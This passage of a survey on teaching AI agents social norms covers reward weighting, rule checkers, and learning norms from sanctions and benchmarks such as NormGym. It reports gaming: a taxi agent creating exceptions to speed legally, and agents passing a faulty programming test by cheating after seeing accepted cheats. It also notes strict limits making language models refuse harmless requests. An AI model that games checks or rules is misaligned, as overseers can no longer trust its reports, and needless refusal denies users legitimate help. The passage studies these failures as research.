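Another option is to limit how much the less important objective can add. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for AI agents that search for information. The agent earns a score between 0 and 1 for its answer, plus 0.25 times a score between 0 and 1 for its progress in finding the right material. A fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one, however well the search went. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from when all its answers to a question score the same.

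The care-home designer could use the norm score as the main reward and add 0.25 times the task return divided by 20. The short, middle and long routes would then score 0.18, 0.64 and 1.13. The long route would still score highest, at 1, after the furniture moved. This works as long as the task return stays between 0 and 20 and the norm scores differ by more than 0.25. The designer would also have to accept that the robot would make the full detour even when carrying urgently needed medicine, unless urgency has its own entry.

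### Switching between policies and taking votes

*Policy orchestration*, a method from Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), combines policies instead of rewards. As Peschl and colleagues describe it, the agent learns one policy from ethical demonstrations and another from the task reward, and a separate program selects which policy chooses each action. An observer can therefore tell which policy chose any given action. But even if each switch between policies is good on its own, the whole trip can be inefficient, because a robot could start down the short route and then turn back to take the longer one. Peschl and colleagues say that combining rewards avoids this inefficiency but makes the agent harder to interpret. Policy orchestration also requires the designer to set the balance between ethics and the task by hand.

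In *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) consider an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. The agent chooses each action by a vote among the theories, giving more weight to those it considers more likely to be correct. Voting helps because theories, like people, may have no common scale. One theory might count lost enjoyment of television, for example, while another counts broken promises. Peschl and colleagues object that someone still has to write out each set of values.

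### Limits on average harm

Developers of language models face similar conflicts, for example between answering a question fully and refusing to help with something dangerous. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, compares 47 training methods for such cases. One of them, Safe RLHF, fits a reward model R to judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model C to judgements of harm. Training then aims to

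maximise the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below ε

where ε is the limit on harm. In practice, the program trains the model on R − λC. It raises the weight λ when the average cost is above the limit, so nobody has to guess the weight in advance.

This formula leads to the coin toss in the common-room example. Let the cost of a trip be 1 minus its norm score, and let the limit be 0.5. While λ is below 4, the robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 4, the robot takes the long route. The middle route never has the highest score, and the best policy within the limit is to take the short route half the time and the long route the other half.

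Paunova describes such limits as hard constraints, but this one restricts only the average. A chatbot could meet it by balancing a few very harmful answers with many harmless ones. The care-home designer can avoid the problem by counting every trip with a norm score below 0.5 as a violation and allowing no violations. The robot would then take the middle route every time. Strict limits also have a drawback in language models, where Paunova warns that they can lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

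### Changing the balance after training

A limit or weight chosen during training may not suit every user. With *rewarded soups*, developers train a separate copy of a language model for each objective and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …

Here θᵢ lists the parameters of the copy trained on objective i, and the shares αᵢ add up to 1. The averaged models come close to the Pareto front, so a user can choose a new balance without further training. In another method, the user states the desired level of each reward in the prompt. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) also describes a system that balances 19 objectives, including honesty and safety, according to the context.

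Separate scores can also improve training when the balance between objectives stays the same. Paunova reports that a method scoring the meaning, structure and format of responses separately reached 73.8% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 41.2% for standard RLHF. However, an unstated norm is harder to score than a requested format. Collecting separate judgements for each objective also costs two to three times as much as asking for one overall preference.

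### Recovering the weights from noisy answers

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study how many comparisons a program needs to learn the balance people want. They assume that people compare weighted sums of the objectives and answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The number of comparisons required grows in proportion to

d × log(1/δ) / ε²

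where d is the number of objectives, ε is the error the designer will accept, and δ is the chance of missing that target. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of comparisons, while halving the acceptable error quadruples it.

Mapping the Pareto front is more demanding because the program has to solve the task for many sets of weights. The number of sets grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d − 1), where ε is the error and d is the number of objectives. At an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, two objectives require about 10 sets and five require about 10,000.

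Cherukuri and Lala tested the approach on a simulated thermostat that had to balance energy use and comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the program recovered 0.232 and 0.768 on average. The recovered weights make one unit of the second objective worth 3.3 units of the first, instead of the correct 2.3. An error of that size could change the care-home robot's route if the true exchange rate were just below 4.

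In these tests, the program already knew how each action scored on each objective and had to learn only the weights. For a norm, the scores may be harder to obtain than the weights. As with inverse reward design, the program cannot learn the weight of an objective that never varies in what people see. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that their method would miss preferences that put one objective strictly first.

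### Who sets the weights and thresholds

None of these methods determines whose priorities the agent should follow, though a flexible system makes it easier to change them. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), the thesis behind MORAL, separates the technical problem of giving a system human goals from the question of "which values we should finally encode".

The people a system affects could set the weights themselves. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, trained a simulated traffic light to minimise the number of times cars stopped. The light kept one road permanently green and the other permanently red, because each car on the red road then stopped only once. In their alternative, a separate network evaluates each objective, and every five seconds the drivers approaching the junction vote on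 how much each objective should count. Drivers stuck at the red light can vote for shorter waits. Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speeds, stops and waiting times. But the designers still choose which objectives people can vote on, and a vote among residents would raise the familiar problems of combining preferences.

In *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), Harland, Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent learn many policies in advance and switch between them when a user reacts badly. A care-home robot could start with the middle route and change to the long one after a resident frowned. The paper presents a design but no experiments. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to misbehave before it can correct itself, and that it may then owe the user an explanation or some repair of the harm.

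### Norms that conflict and norms that nobody listed

Suppose the home also has a norm that soup must arrive within 8 steps, while it is hot. Only the short route is fast enough, and it breaks the television norm. With a weighted sum, the robot would still choose a route, but perhaps not for a reason residents would accept. To use "norm first", the designers would have to specify which norm comes first. Thresholds on both norms would rule out every route. A care worker might cross quickly and apologise, but the robot would give an apology no value unless one of its objectives measured it.

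Having many norms is also a problem. Vamplew and colleagues say that most multi-objective research considers only two to four objectives, and that many of its algorithms become inefficient with more. Covering the basic human values in one psychological theory would take ten objectives. A care home has far more than ten norms, so a designer would have to group them. Combining norms into one score brings back the weighted sum and its hidden trade-offs.

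Paunova lists discovering objectives automatically as an open problem and suggests looking for patterns in how people disagree. This might reveal that some residents value speed and others quiet. It would be less likely to reveal a norm that everyone accepts. For example, all the residents leave the absent resident's chair free, so the robot would not learn from their disagreements that its list of objectives should include this.

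## Stating norms as explicit rules

Residents who all leave a chair free could tell the designer about the custom, and she could write it down as a rule. A program could then check the robot's behaviour against a formal version of the rule. She could also turn a broader principle into a reward formula, or use a language model to grade the robot against the rule in ordinary words.

### Rules that a program can check

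In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) group rules into *institutions*, such as a shop with its buyers, sellers and goods. Each norm joins a qualifier to a role, an action and an object, as in must(buyer, pays, cash). The designer specifies which robot is the buyer and which of its movements count as paying. A program can then mark each norm as fulfilled, violated or neither, and turn the result into reward. If buyers must pay before taking the goods, a robot still walking to the shelf has neither fulfilled nor violated the norm. Because the norms mention roles instead of particular machines, a designer could reuse norms written for one care home in another by linking them to the new home's chairs and television.

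Most rules also have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, to decide during training whether the agent had broken a rule and should be punished. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this work and lets several stakeholders contribute exceptions by supplying arguments about when a rule applies. A program then works out which arguments to accept.

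For example, an autonomous taxi has stopped in a road where stopping is banned. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop briefly for customers, which defeats the ban. The police argue that there is a free parking place nearby, which defeats the company's argument. The ban therefore applies again, and the program records −1 for a violation instead of 0.

The taxi learns each action's expected task reward and expected violations. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. In Alcaraz's example, stopping in the road for a customer has a reward of 100, driving on to the parking place at 70 km/h has a reward of 80, and driving there at 50 km/h has a reward of 60. The taxi drives there at 50 km/h, because stopping in the road is banned and 70 km/h is over the speed limit.

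Alcaraz prefers this ordering to subtracting a penalty, because a large enough task reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. Neufeld also kept violations separate from the task reward and found the method effective whatever the size of the punishment. A margin of tolerance can make Alcaraz's system less strict. If crossing in front of sleeping residents were not a violation, a margin of 0.3 would let the care-home robot cross when it was at least 70% sure that everyone was asleep. A margin of 1 would let it cross on every trip.

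Other systems block forbidden actions before the agent can take them. Alcaraz objects that such a blocker may allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For instance, if the television is off, the blocker lets the robot start crossing in front of it, and a resident may then switch it on when the robot is halfway. A robot that had learned to predict violations might have expected this from earlier evenings. But it would have had to obstruct some views to learn, and a blocker could have prevented those violations.

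### Exceptions as loopholes

Alcaraz tested the taxi on a small grid. After 2 million training steps, it scored 77 without breaking a rule; the best possible score without a violation was 79. In another version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had picked up a passenger. The rules allowed it to speed in the evening with a passenger on board, on the grounds that the customer was late. The taxi learned to wait until evening to collect the passenger, which allowed it to speed.

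Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent obeys the rule as written but defeats its purpose by creating the conditions for an exception. In another example, an agent in a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts.

Alcaraz's remedy is to count an act against the agent, even if an exception would normally excuse it, when the agent was responsible for the exception. The agent is responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Avoiding these acts ranks below avoiding actual violations but above earning the task reward. A care-home robot would therefore no longer benefit from switching off the television in order to cross. But the remedy could also discourage courtesy. If the designer had made advertisement breaks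 an exception, a robot that waited for one before crossing would be responsible for the exception, because it could have gone behind the chairs at once.

### Moral principles as formulas

A designer can also reward an agent for following a general moral principle. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained language-model agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. One reward came from deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties, and another from utilitarian ethics, which judges them by the total good they produce:

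Deontological reward = −ξ if the agent defects after the other player cooperated, and 0 otherwise

Utilitarian reward = the agent's points + the other player's points

Here ξ is a fixed penalty. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the other player gets nothing. Cooperating then raises the combined score by 2 whatever the other player does, so cooperating earns a higher utilitarian reward even against a defector. The deontological reward is 0 for either choice if the other player has just defected.

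In the common room, the utilitarian reward is a welfare term with a coefficient of 1, so it penalizes blocking thirty residents' view six times as much as blocking five residents' view. A deontological penalty would be the same for one resident as for thirty. A summary on Tennant's website, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), reports that deontological training carried over to four other games better than utilitarian training did. One possible reason is that the utilitarian agent has to work out new totals whenever the payoffs change.

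In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used written dilemmas rather than games. One dilemma is whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, choose an action for each dilemma under utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics (judging an action by what it shows about a person's character). They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed.

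The model earned 3 points for choosing the action its theory favoured, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point overall, while a right choice earned at least 3. An and Du tested the models on 50 other dilemmas.

| Target | Alignment score before training | Best score during training |
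|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | No improvement |

The three scores for a model add up to 1 and show how strongly it leans towards each theory, so a utilitarian score of 0.964 does not mean that it made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. An and Du also picked each model's best point in training by its score on the test dilemmas, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell. An and Du suggest that training for virtue ethics failed because the model already leaned that way, but its starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

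Principles can also come from watching what people do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in a simple game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and each tried to cross first without a collision. In successful encounters, it became clear early who would cross first, one player claimed priority while the other gave way, and priority tended to go to the player with the better starting position or speed.

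The researchers then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, adding these terms to its task reward at every step:

0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90

ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score, and E is the accumulated uncertainty about the outcome. S is the sum of the players' social value orientations in degrees, and it is close to 90 when one player claims priority and the other gives way. The agent's estimated probability of collision settled at about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for one trained on the task reward alone. In games among ten programs, the agent also achieved the highest combined score with its partners.

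The added terms may not explain the whole improvement, because Yang and colleagues also doubled the weight on the probability of a collision for this agent. The formula also has no separate term for the starting advantage. In another test, they put all three principles into a language model's prompt and trained a small, fast program to copy its decisions. Pairs of one person and this program had a combined score 43% higher than pairs of people. Programs trained to imitate people's play did worse, which suggests that stating the principles added something that imitation missed.

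### Principles in plain words

Language models can apply principles that nobody has expressed as a formula. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of written principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the developers used its choices in place of human judgements about harmlessness to train a reward model.

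OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, used more specific criteria. OpenAI divided its policy on refusing requests into short statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental", and a language model estimated whether each was true. A weighted sum of these estimates was added to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. A grading rubric similarly gives points for each criterion an answer meets. A rubric for the care-home robot might give 3 points for keeping the view clear and 2 for delivering the tray while the food is hot.

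AI companies also publish longer statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains values and the reasons for them, but also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses. Explaining the reasons may help a model handle unforeseen cases, but it also leaves more to the model's interpretation.

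### "Do not block residents' view"

Suppose the care-home designer writes the rule "do not block residents' view" and subtracts 5 points whenever the robot comes between a resident and the television. That penalty is enough to make the robot go around. The rule works for the case she had in mind, but its wording leaves many other cases unclear.

| Case | What the rule does not settle |
|---|---|
| The robot passes in front of an empty chair whose owner is coming straight back | Whether someone who has stepped out still has a view to protect |
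| The robot parks in the chair that everyone keeps free | Anything, since the custom has nothing to do with the view |
| The robot is bringing equipment for a medical emergency | Whether the emergency comes first, and who can declare one |
| One resident waves the robot through while four others watch | Whether one person can give permission for all five |
| The robot switches off the television and then crosses | Whether the rule protects the view or the programme |

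A penalty can handle the emergency if the rest of the reward reflects how urgent it is. If each step took away 3 points instead of 1, the short route would score 20 − 18 − 5 = −3 and the long route 20 − 30 = −10, so the robot would take the short route. If avoiding violations always took priority, as in Alcaraz's system, the robot would take the long route unless somebody had written an exception for emergencies.

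The wave could also be an exception, which the argument "other residents are still watching" would defeat. But the program that turns camera images into facts would first have to distinguish a wave that means "come through" from one that means "go away". The designer would have to decide whether the permission lasts for one trip or the whole evening.

### Filling the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that no list of exceptions can be complete. The worker in their example doesn't need such a list, because her contract has *implied terms* as well as written ones. She walks round the vase without being told to. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed.

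The right action also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the same patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call building a community's particular norms into an AI system "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract". They conjecture that the system must instead be able to consult norms outside its reward, as the worker does.

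This is a strong objection to relying on written rules alone, but people still find contracts worth writing. They sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate or have a court settle disputes. The care-home designer could also leave gaps on purpose, revising the rules with residents every month and having the robot ask staff about unclear cases.

Rules also make it easier for residents to take part. They can read "do not block residents' view", object that it ignores the view from the window, and propose a change. This would be much harder with the numbers inside a reward model. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists transparency and low cost as strengths of written moral rewards, and simplicity and inflexibility as weaknesses.

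This transparency has limits, because people can read a rule and still not know what an agent has learned from it. The taxi's rules, for example, didn't mention waiting for the evening. Changing the rules can also be difficult. In Alcaraz's system, staff can switch a rule on or off if the agent has trained for this, but adding a new rule requires more training. A language model can read a new rule immediately, but it may not follow it reliably.

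Another difficulty is that some parts of a job are easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research showing that strong incentives for the measurable parts can make people neglect the rest. For example, schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test results, which may lead them to spend too much time preparing pupils for tests. Speed is the easily measured part of the robot's job. If the designer reduced the penalty for each step from 1 point to 0.3, the short route's advantage would shrink from 4 points to 1.2. Even a rough, low estimate of how much the residents mind could then be enough to make the robot take the longer route.

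A language model that grades the robot by a plain-language rule can fill some of the rule's gaps, because it has learned much from text about how people behave. It would probably give the robot a good grade for crossing in front of the television with a defibrillator. But it could not take into account that one of the chairs belongs to a resident who is away for the week unless somebody supplied that fact or the model could learn it from how the others reacted.

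## Learning unwritten norms from people's reactions

Nobody has told the care-home robot that one of the chairs belongs to a resident who is away for the week, but if it parked there, somebody would probably frown, tut or ask it to move. *Normative competence* is the ability to work out from such reactions which norms a community enforces, and to act on them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield and colleagues break it into detecting a sanction, attributing it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjusting later behaviour. Attribution can be difficult. If the robot was also beeping and standing next to someone asleep, a resident's frown could be about the chair, the noise or how close the robot was to the sleeper.

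### Why designers can't supply every norm in advance

Language models learn many norms from their training text, such as how people queue or how loudly they talk in a library. Wynn and colleagues argue that such text can't be enough, because norms differ between groups and can appear or change within a single episode of repeated interaction. Training text also goes out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) gives the example that robots trained on children's stories could keep following parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion.

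Written rules are of limited help in learning norms. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield point out that even whether a driver has broken a speed limit can depend on visibility and whether children were nearby, and that the rules people enforce can come to differ from the ones they announce. People also seldom explain their reactions; online communities, for example, often remove or ignore a post without saying why. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) adds that rules for punishing violations vary substantially between societies, so a frown might be a serious rebuke in one home and mean very little in another.

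### How silly rules show whether anyone enforces the norms

A newcomer has to learn silly rules along with the important ones, and the simulations by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield suggest why a group might want it to. In each simulated encounter, one member was the possible victim of a rule-breaker and another was a bystander. The rule-breaker obeyed only if the bystander was someone who punished violations. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 point if the rule-breaker obeyed and lost 1 otherwise, so membership was worth having only if more than half of the bystanders were punishers. Members estimated that share from experience:

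estimated share of punishers = a / (a + b)

Here a goes up by 1 whenever the member meets a punisher, and b goes up by 1 whenever the member meets a non-punisher. In a settled group, a started at 30 and b at 20, so the estimate was 60%, and meeting one non-punisher would lower it only to 59%. To simulate a crisis of confidence, the researchers started a at 1.2 and b at 0.8. The estimate was still 60%, but meeting one non-punisher would lower it to 40%, below the level at which membership is worthwhile.

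If every rule is important, members must risk losses to improve an uncertain estimate. If nine encounters in ten involve silly rules, they observe ten bystanders for every encounter that could hurt them. After a false alarm, about three quarters of the groups with this many easy-to-follow silly rules survived, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble connecting their illness with the berry. They got better at avoiding it when other agents punished anyone who ate it, because the punishment came at once. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised the group's returns further, because the pointless rule helped the agents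 learn to enforce and obey rules in general.

A robot still needs to distinguish silly rules from important ones. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield expect silly rules to vary arbitrarily between places, while important rules should vary only where circumstances differ. A robot that moved to a new home should therefore expect different customs about chairs, but not about pushing people over. If obeying every rule would have serious drawbacks, it should compromise on the silly ones first. The researchers leave open what would happen if many machines ignored silly rules. If ten robots parked anywhere and nobody objected, residents might become less sure that anyone would object to something worse.

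### Rewarding agreement with the group's sanctions

In Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, every agent can see every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a *classifier*, a network that looks at a situation and estimates the probability p that the group would punish the behaviour in it. The training loss is −log p if punishment followed and −log(1 − p) if it did not. The agent then receives an extra reward whenever it punishes somebody:

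- +α if p is at least 0.5
- −β if p is below 0.5

If the agent doesn't punish anyone, the extra reward is 0. The term therefore rewards an agent for enforcing norms in agreement with the group. It doesn't reward obedience directly, but agents learn to obey because punishment from others lowers their reward.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games that require both effort and agreement. In one, agents replant berry bushes in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. The group does best by settling on a single colour, but every agent would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Agents can punish each other with a beam. The first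 hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

Groups with the extra reward earned more in both games and were more likely to settle on one colour or one kind of pollution. They punished at least as much as ordinary learning agents, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished. However, the method amplified whatever pattern of punishment first arose by chance. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

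The results also depended on two conditions that a care home would not meet. First, the researchers stopped training the classifier partway through, because otherwise the group's returns rose early and then fell. They suspect that once agents stopped breaking a rule, the classifier had no more examples of violations and lost what it had learned about the rule. Second, the agents learned from a public record of sanctions. When they learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves, they did better than ordinary agents but worse than with the public record.

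The method also counts every missed chance to punish as approval, such as each moment when a driver within earshot does not honk. But people often show disapproval by going quiet, and a classifier trained this way on the common room would label that silence as approval.

### Inferring rules from what people do and avoid

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, learn without any sanctions. Each one assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. If people keep passing up something they would be expected to want, a norm may explain why. The agent starts with a list of candidate norms and updates its belief in each one after every action it sees:

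P(norm given action) ∝ P(action given norm) × P(norm)

The agent calculates P(action given norm) by working out how good each action would be for somebody who obeyed the norm, and assuming that better actions are more likely. Inverse reward design uses the same kind of inference, but to learn one person's reward rather than a rule that everyone shares.

Suppose the common room has five equally comfortable chairs. A resident would pick the absent resident's chair one time in five if there were no norm against using it, and one time in a hundred if there were. Suppose also that if the robot parked there, somebody would scold it 90% of the time with the norm and 5% of the time without it.

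| What the robot observes | Effect on the odds that a norm protects the chair |
|---|---|
| A resident sits somewhere else | Multiplied by 1.24 |
| A resident sits in the chair | Divided by 20 |
| The robot parks there and somebody scolds it | Multiplied by 18 |
| The robot parks there and nobody reacts | Divided by 9.5 |

If the robot starts out 5% sure of the norm, it has to see 28 residents in a row sit elsewhere before it is 95% sure. One scolding raises its belief to just under 50%, and two raise it to about 94%. The robot therefore learns much faster from sanctions than from obedience. It can also learn from sanctions without offending anyone, because seeing a visitor who doesn't know the home's customs get scolded for sitting in the chair also multiplies the odds by 18.

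Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated orchard where agents had roles such as cleaner and farmer. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on picking apples in another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it got dirty. A newcomer, given a list of 68 candidate norms, watched them and learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

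The newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions and concluded that moving was forbidden. It also missed a real duty. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples but often failed to catch up with them, so the newcomer doubted that the duty existed.

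In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. The agents passed on a ban on overpicking even when each lived for only 50 steps, but they gradually forgot their duties even when each lived for 600. An observer sees evidence of a ban all the time, but sees evidence of a role's duty only when someone in that role has to act. Likewise, the robot in a care home could soon learn to keep off the chair, but it might take much longer to learn that whoever finishes the biscuits has to tell the kitchen.

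### Fifty invented norms

In NormGym, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, a newcomer enters a simulated community of six to ten agents, such as the customers of a café, and has to reach a target and then leave. One hidden norm applies to everyone. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary norms, so a language model could not recall them from its training.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
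| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter takes one step right, then runs straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange, green and blue shirts each have their own exit |

If an agent makes a forbidden move, a red cross appears on it. The newcomer's reward at each step is

task reward − λ × sanction

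where the sanction is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise. Each of the two goals earns 10 points, each step costs 0.1 and a collision costs 5. With λ set at 20, a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task. A newcomer that knows the norm therefore has every reason to obey it, and the challenge is to find out what it is.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are sanctions to observe. After each step, a language model records its estimate of the norm and its confidence in that estimate. The researchers then freeze the final estimate and test the newcomer using it, both in the café with new starting positions and goals and in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library or a bank. In every test, the shortest path breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the task without a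 violation.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best deep reinforcement learner | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best small open model | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best human result on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was discovering them. Fifty people each tried two norms from a sample of 25, and the human figure uses the best result for each norm rather than an average, because the aim was to confirm that people could solve the task. Anthropic has since released a newer Opus model, so the top score may already be out of date.

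The deep reinforcement learners trained on each norm for a million steps and still did badly. One completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but completed only 10.7% with the penalties. Subtracting sanctions from the reward may have led it to explore less before it had found its goals.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, but not from other people's

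The language models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then stalled, even though the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and almost not at all after watching others obey. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps it saw 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted this, but it changed its mind only when it was sanctioned itself. But most of the people who took the test said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

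A robot that learns norms only from its own mistakes has to offend people at least once for each norm, and often more than once. In a home with hundreds of norms, people might well return the robot before it had learned them all.

The models also inferred rules that did not exist. When Li and colleagues split Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% were spurious, such as keeping out of a region that no norm protected. These rules need not cause violations, but they would make a care robot take pointless detours.

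Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, or about 7 of 51 tests, but its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched other agents. Larger models might gain more, but the researchers didn't train any.

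### Copying habits along with the norm

NormGym's red crosses show who broke the norm and when. Wynn and colleagues studied a less informative sanction, a refusal to talk. Their newcomer, a small language model, answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by debating them with two other models. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms included writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble".

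A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten debates almost never learned the norm, even when Claude Sonnet, a leading model, wrote its messages. The researchers then added a *normative module*, a separate component to edit each message to fit the norm before the newcomer sends it.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble those of the other two agents |
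| Infer + Edit | Writes down the rule behind the others' messages, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each of the others takes the norm to be, and revises its own guess after every debate |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that followed the norm with the newcomer's messages that met with a refusal |

All four helped considerably, but none was reliable. Results varied with the type of norm and with the model behind the module.

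Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents personal habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a particular symbol, and the habits were adding a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The module inferred that every response had to contain all four. In general, the models that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. The modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

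Copying everything could be a sensible precaution when it has no downside. The researchers therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Copying the sonnet left little room to answer the question or follow the norm. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half for the combination that had done best. Children also imitate unnecessary actions, often because they think the actions are norms, but they do so less when imitation has a downside.

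Li and colleagues found less copying in a similar test. They gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had previously solved perfectly. It still solved six perfectly, but this was an easier test than a first encounter because it had already shown that it could learn these norms.

Wynn and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask whether others would have punished a message that lacked a given habit. A newcomer to the debate could test this by leaving the triangle out of one message and seeing whether the others still answered. In a care home such experiments try people's patience, so a robot should reserve them for customs that are burdensome to follow and would do little harm if broken.

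### When the group cheats

Agents that copy their peers can also pick up bad conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In several of the 17 experiments, agents could first read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing what an automatic check had accepted.

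| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, all with the same OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw one.

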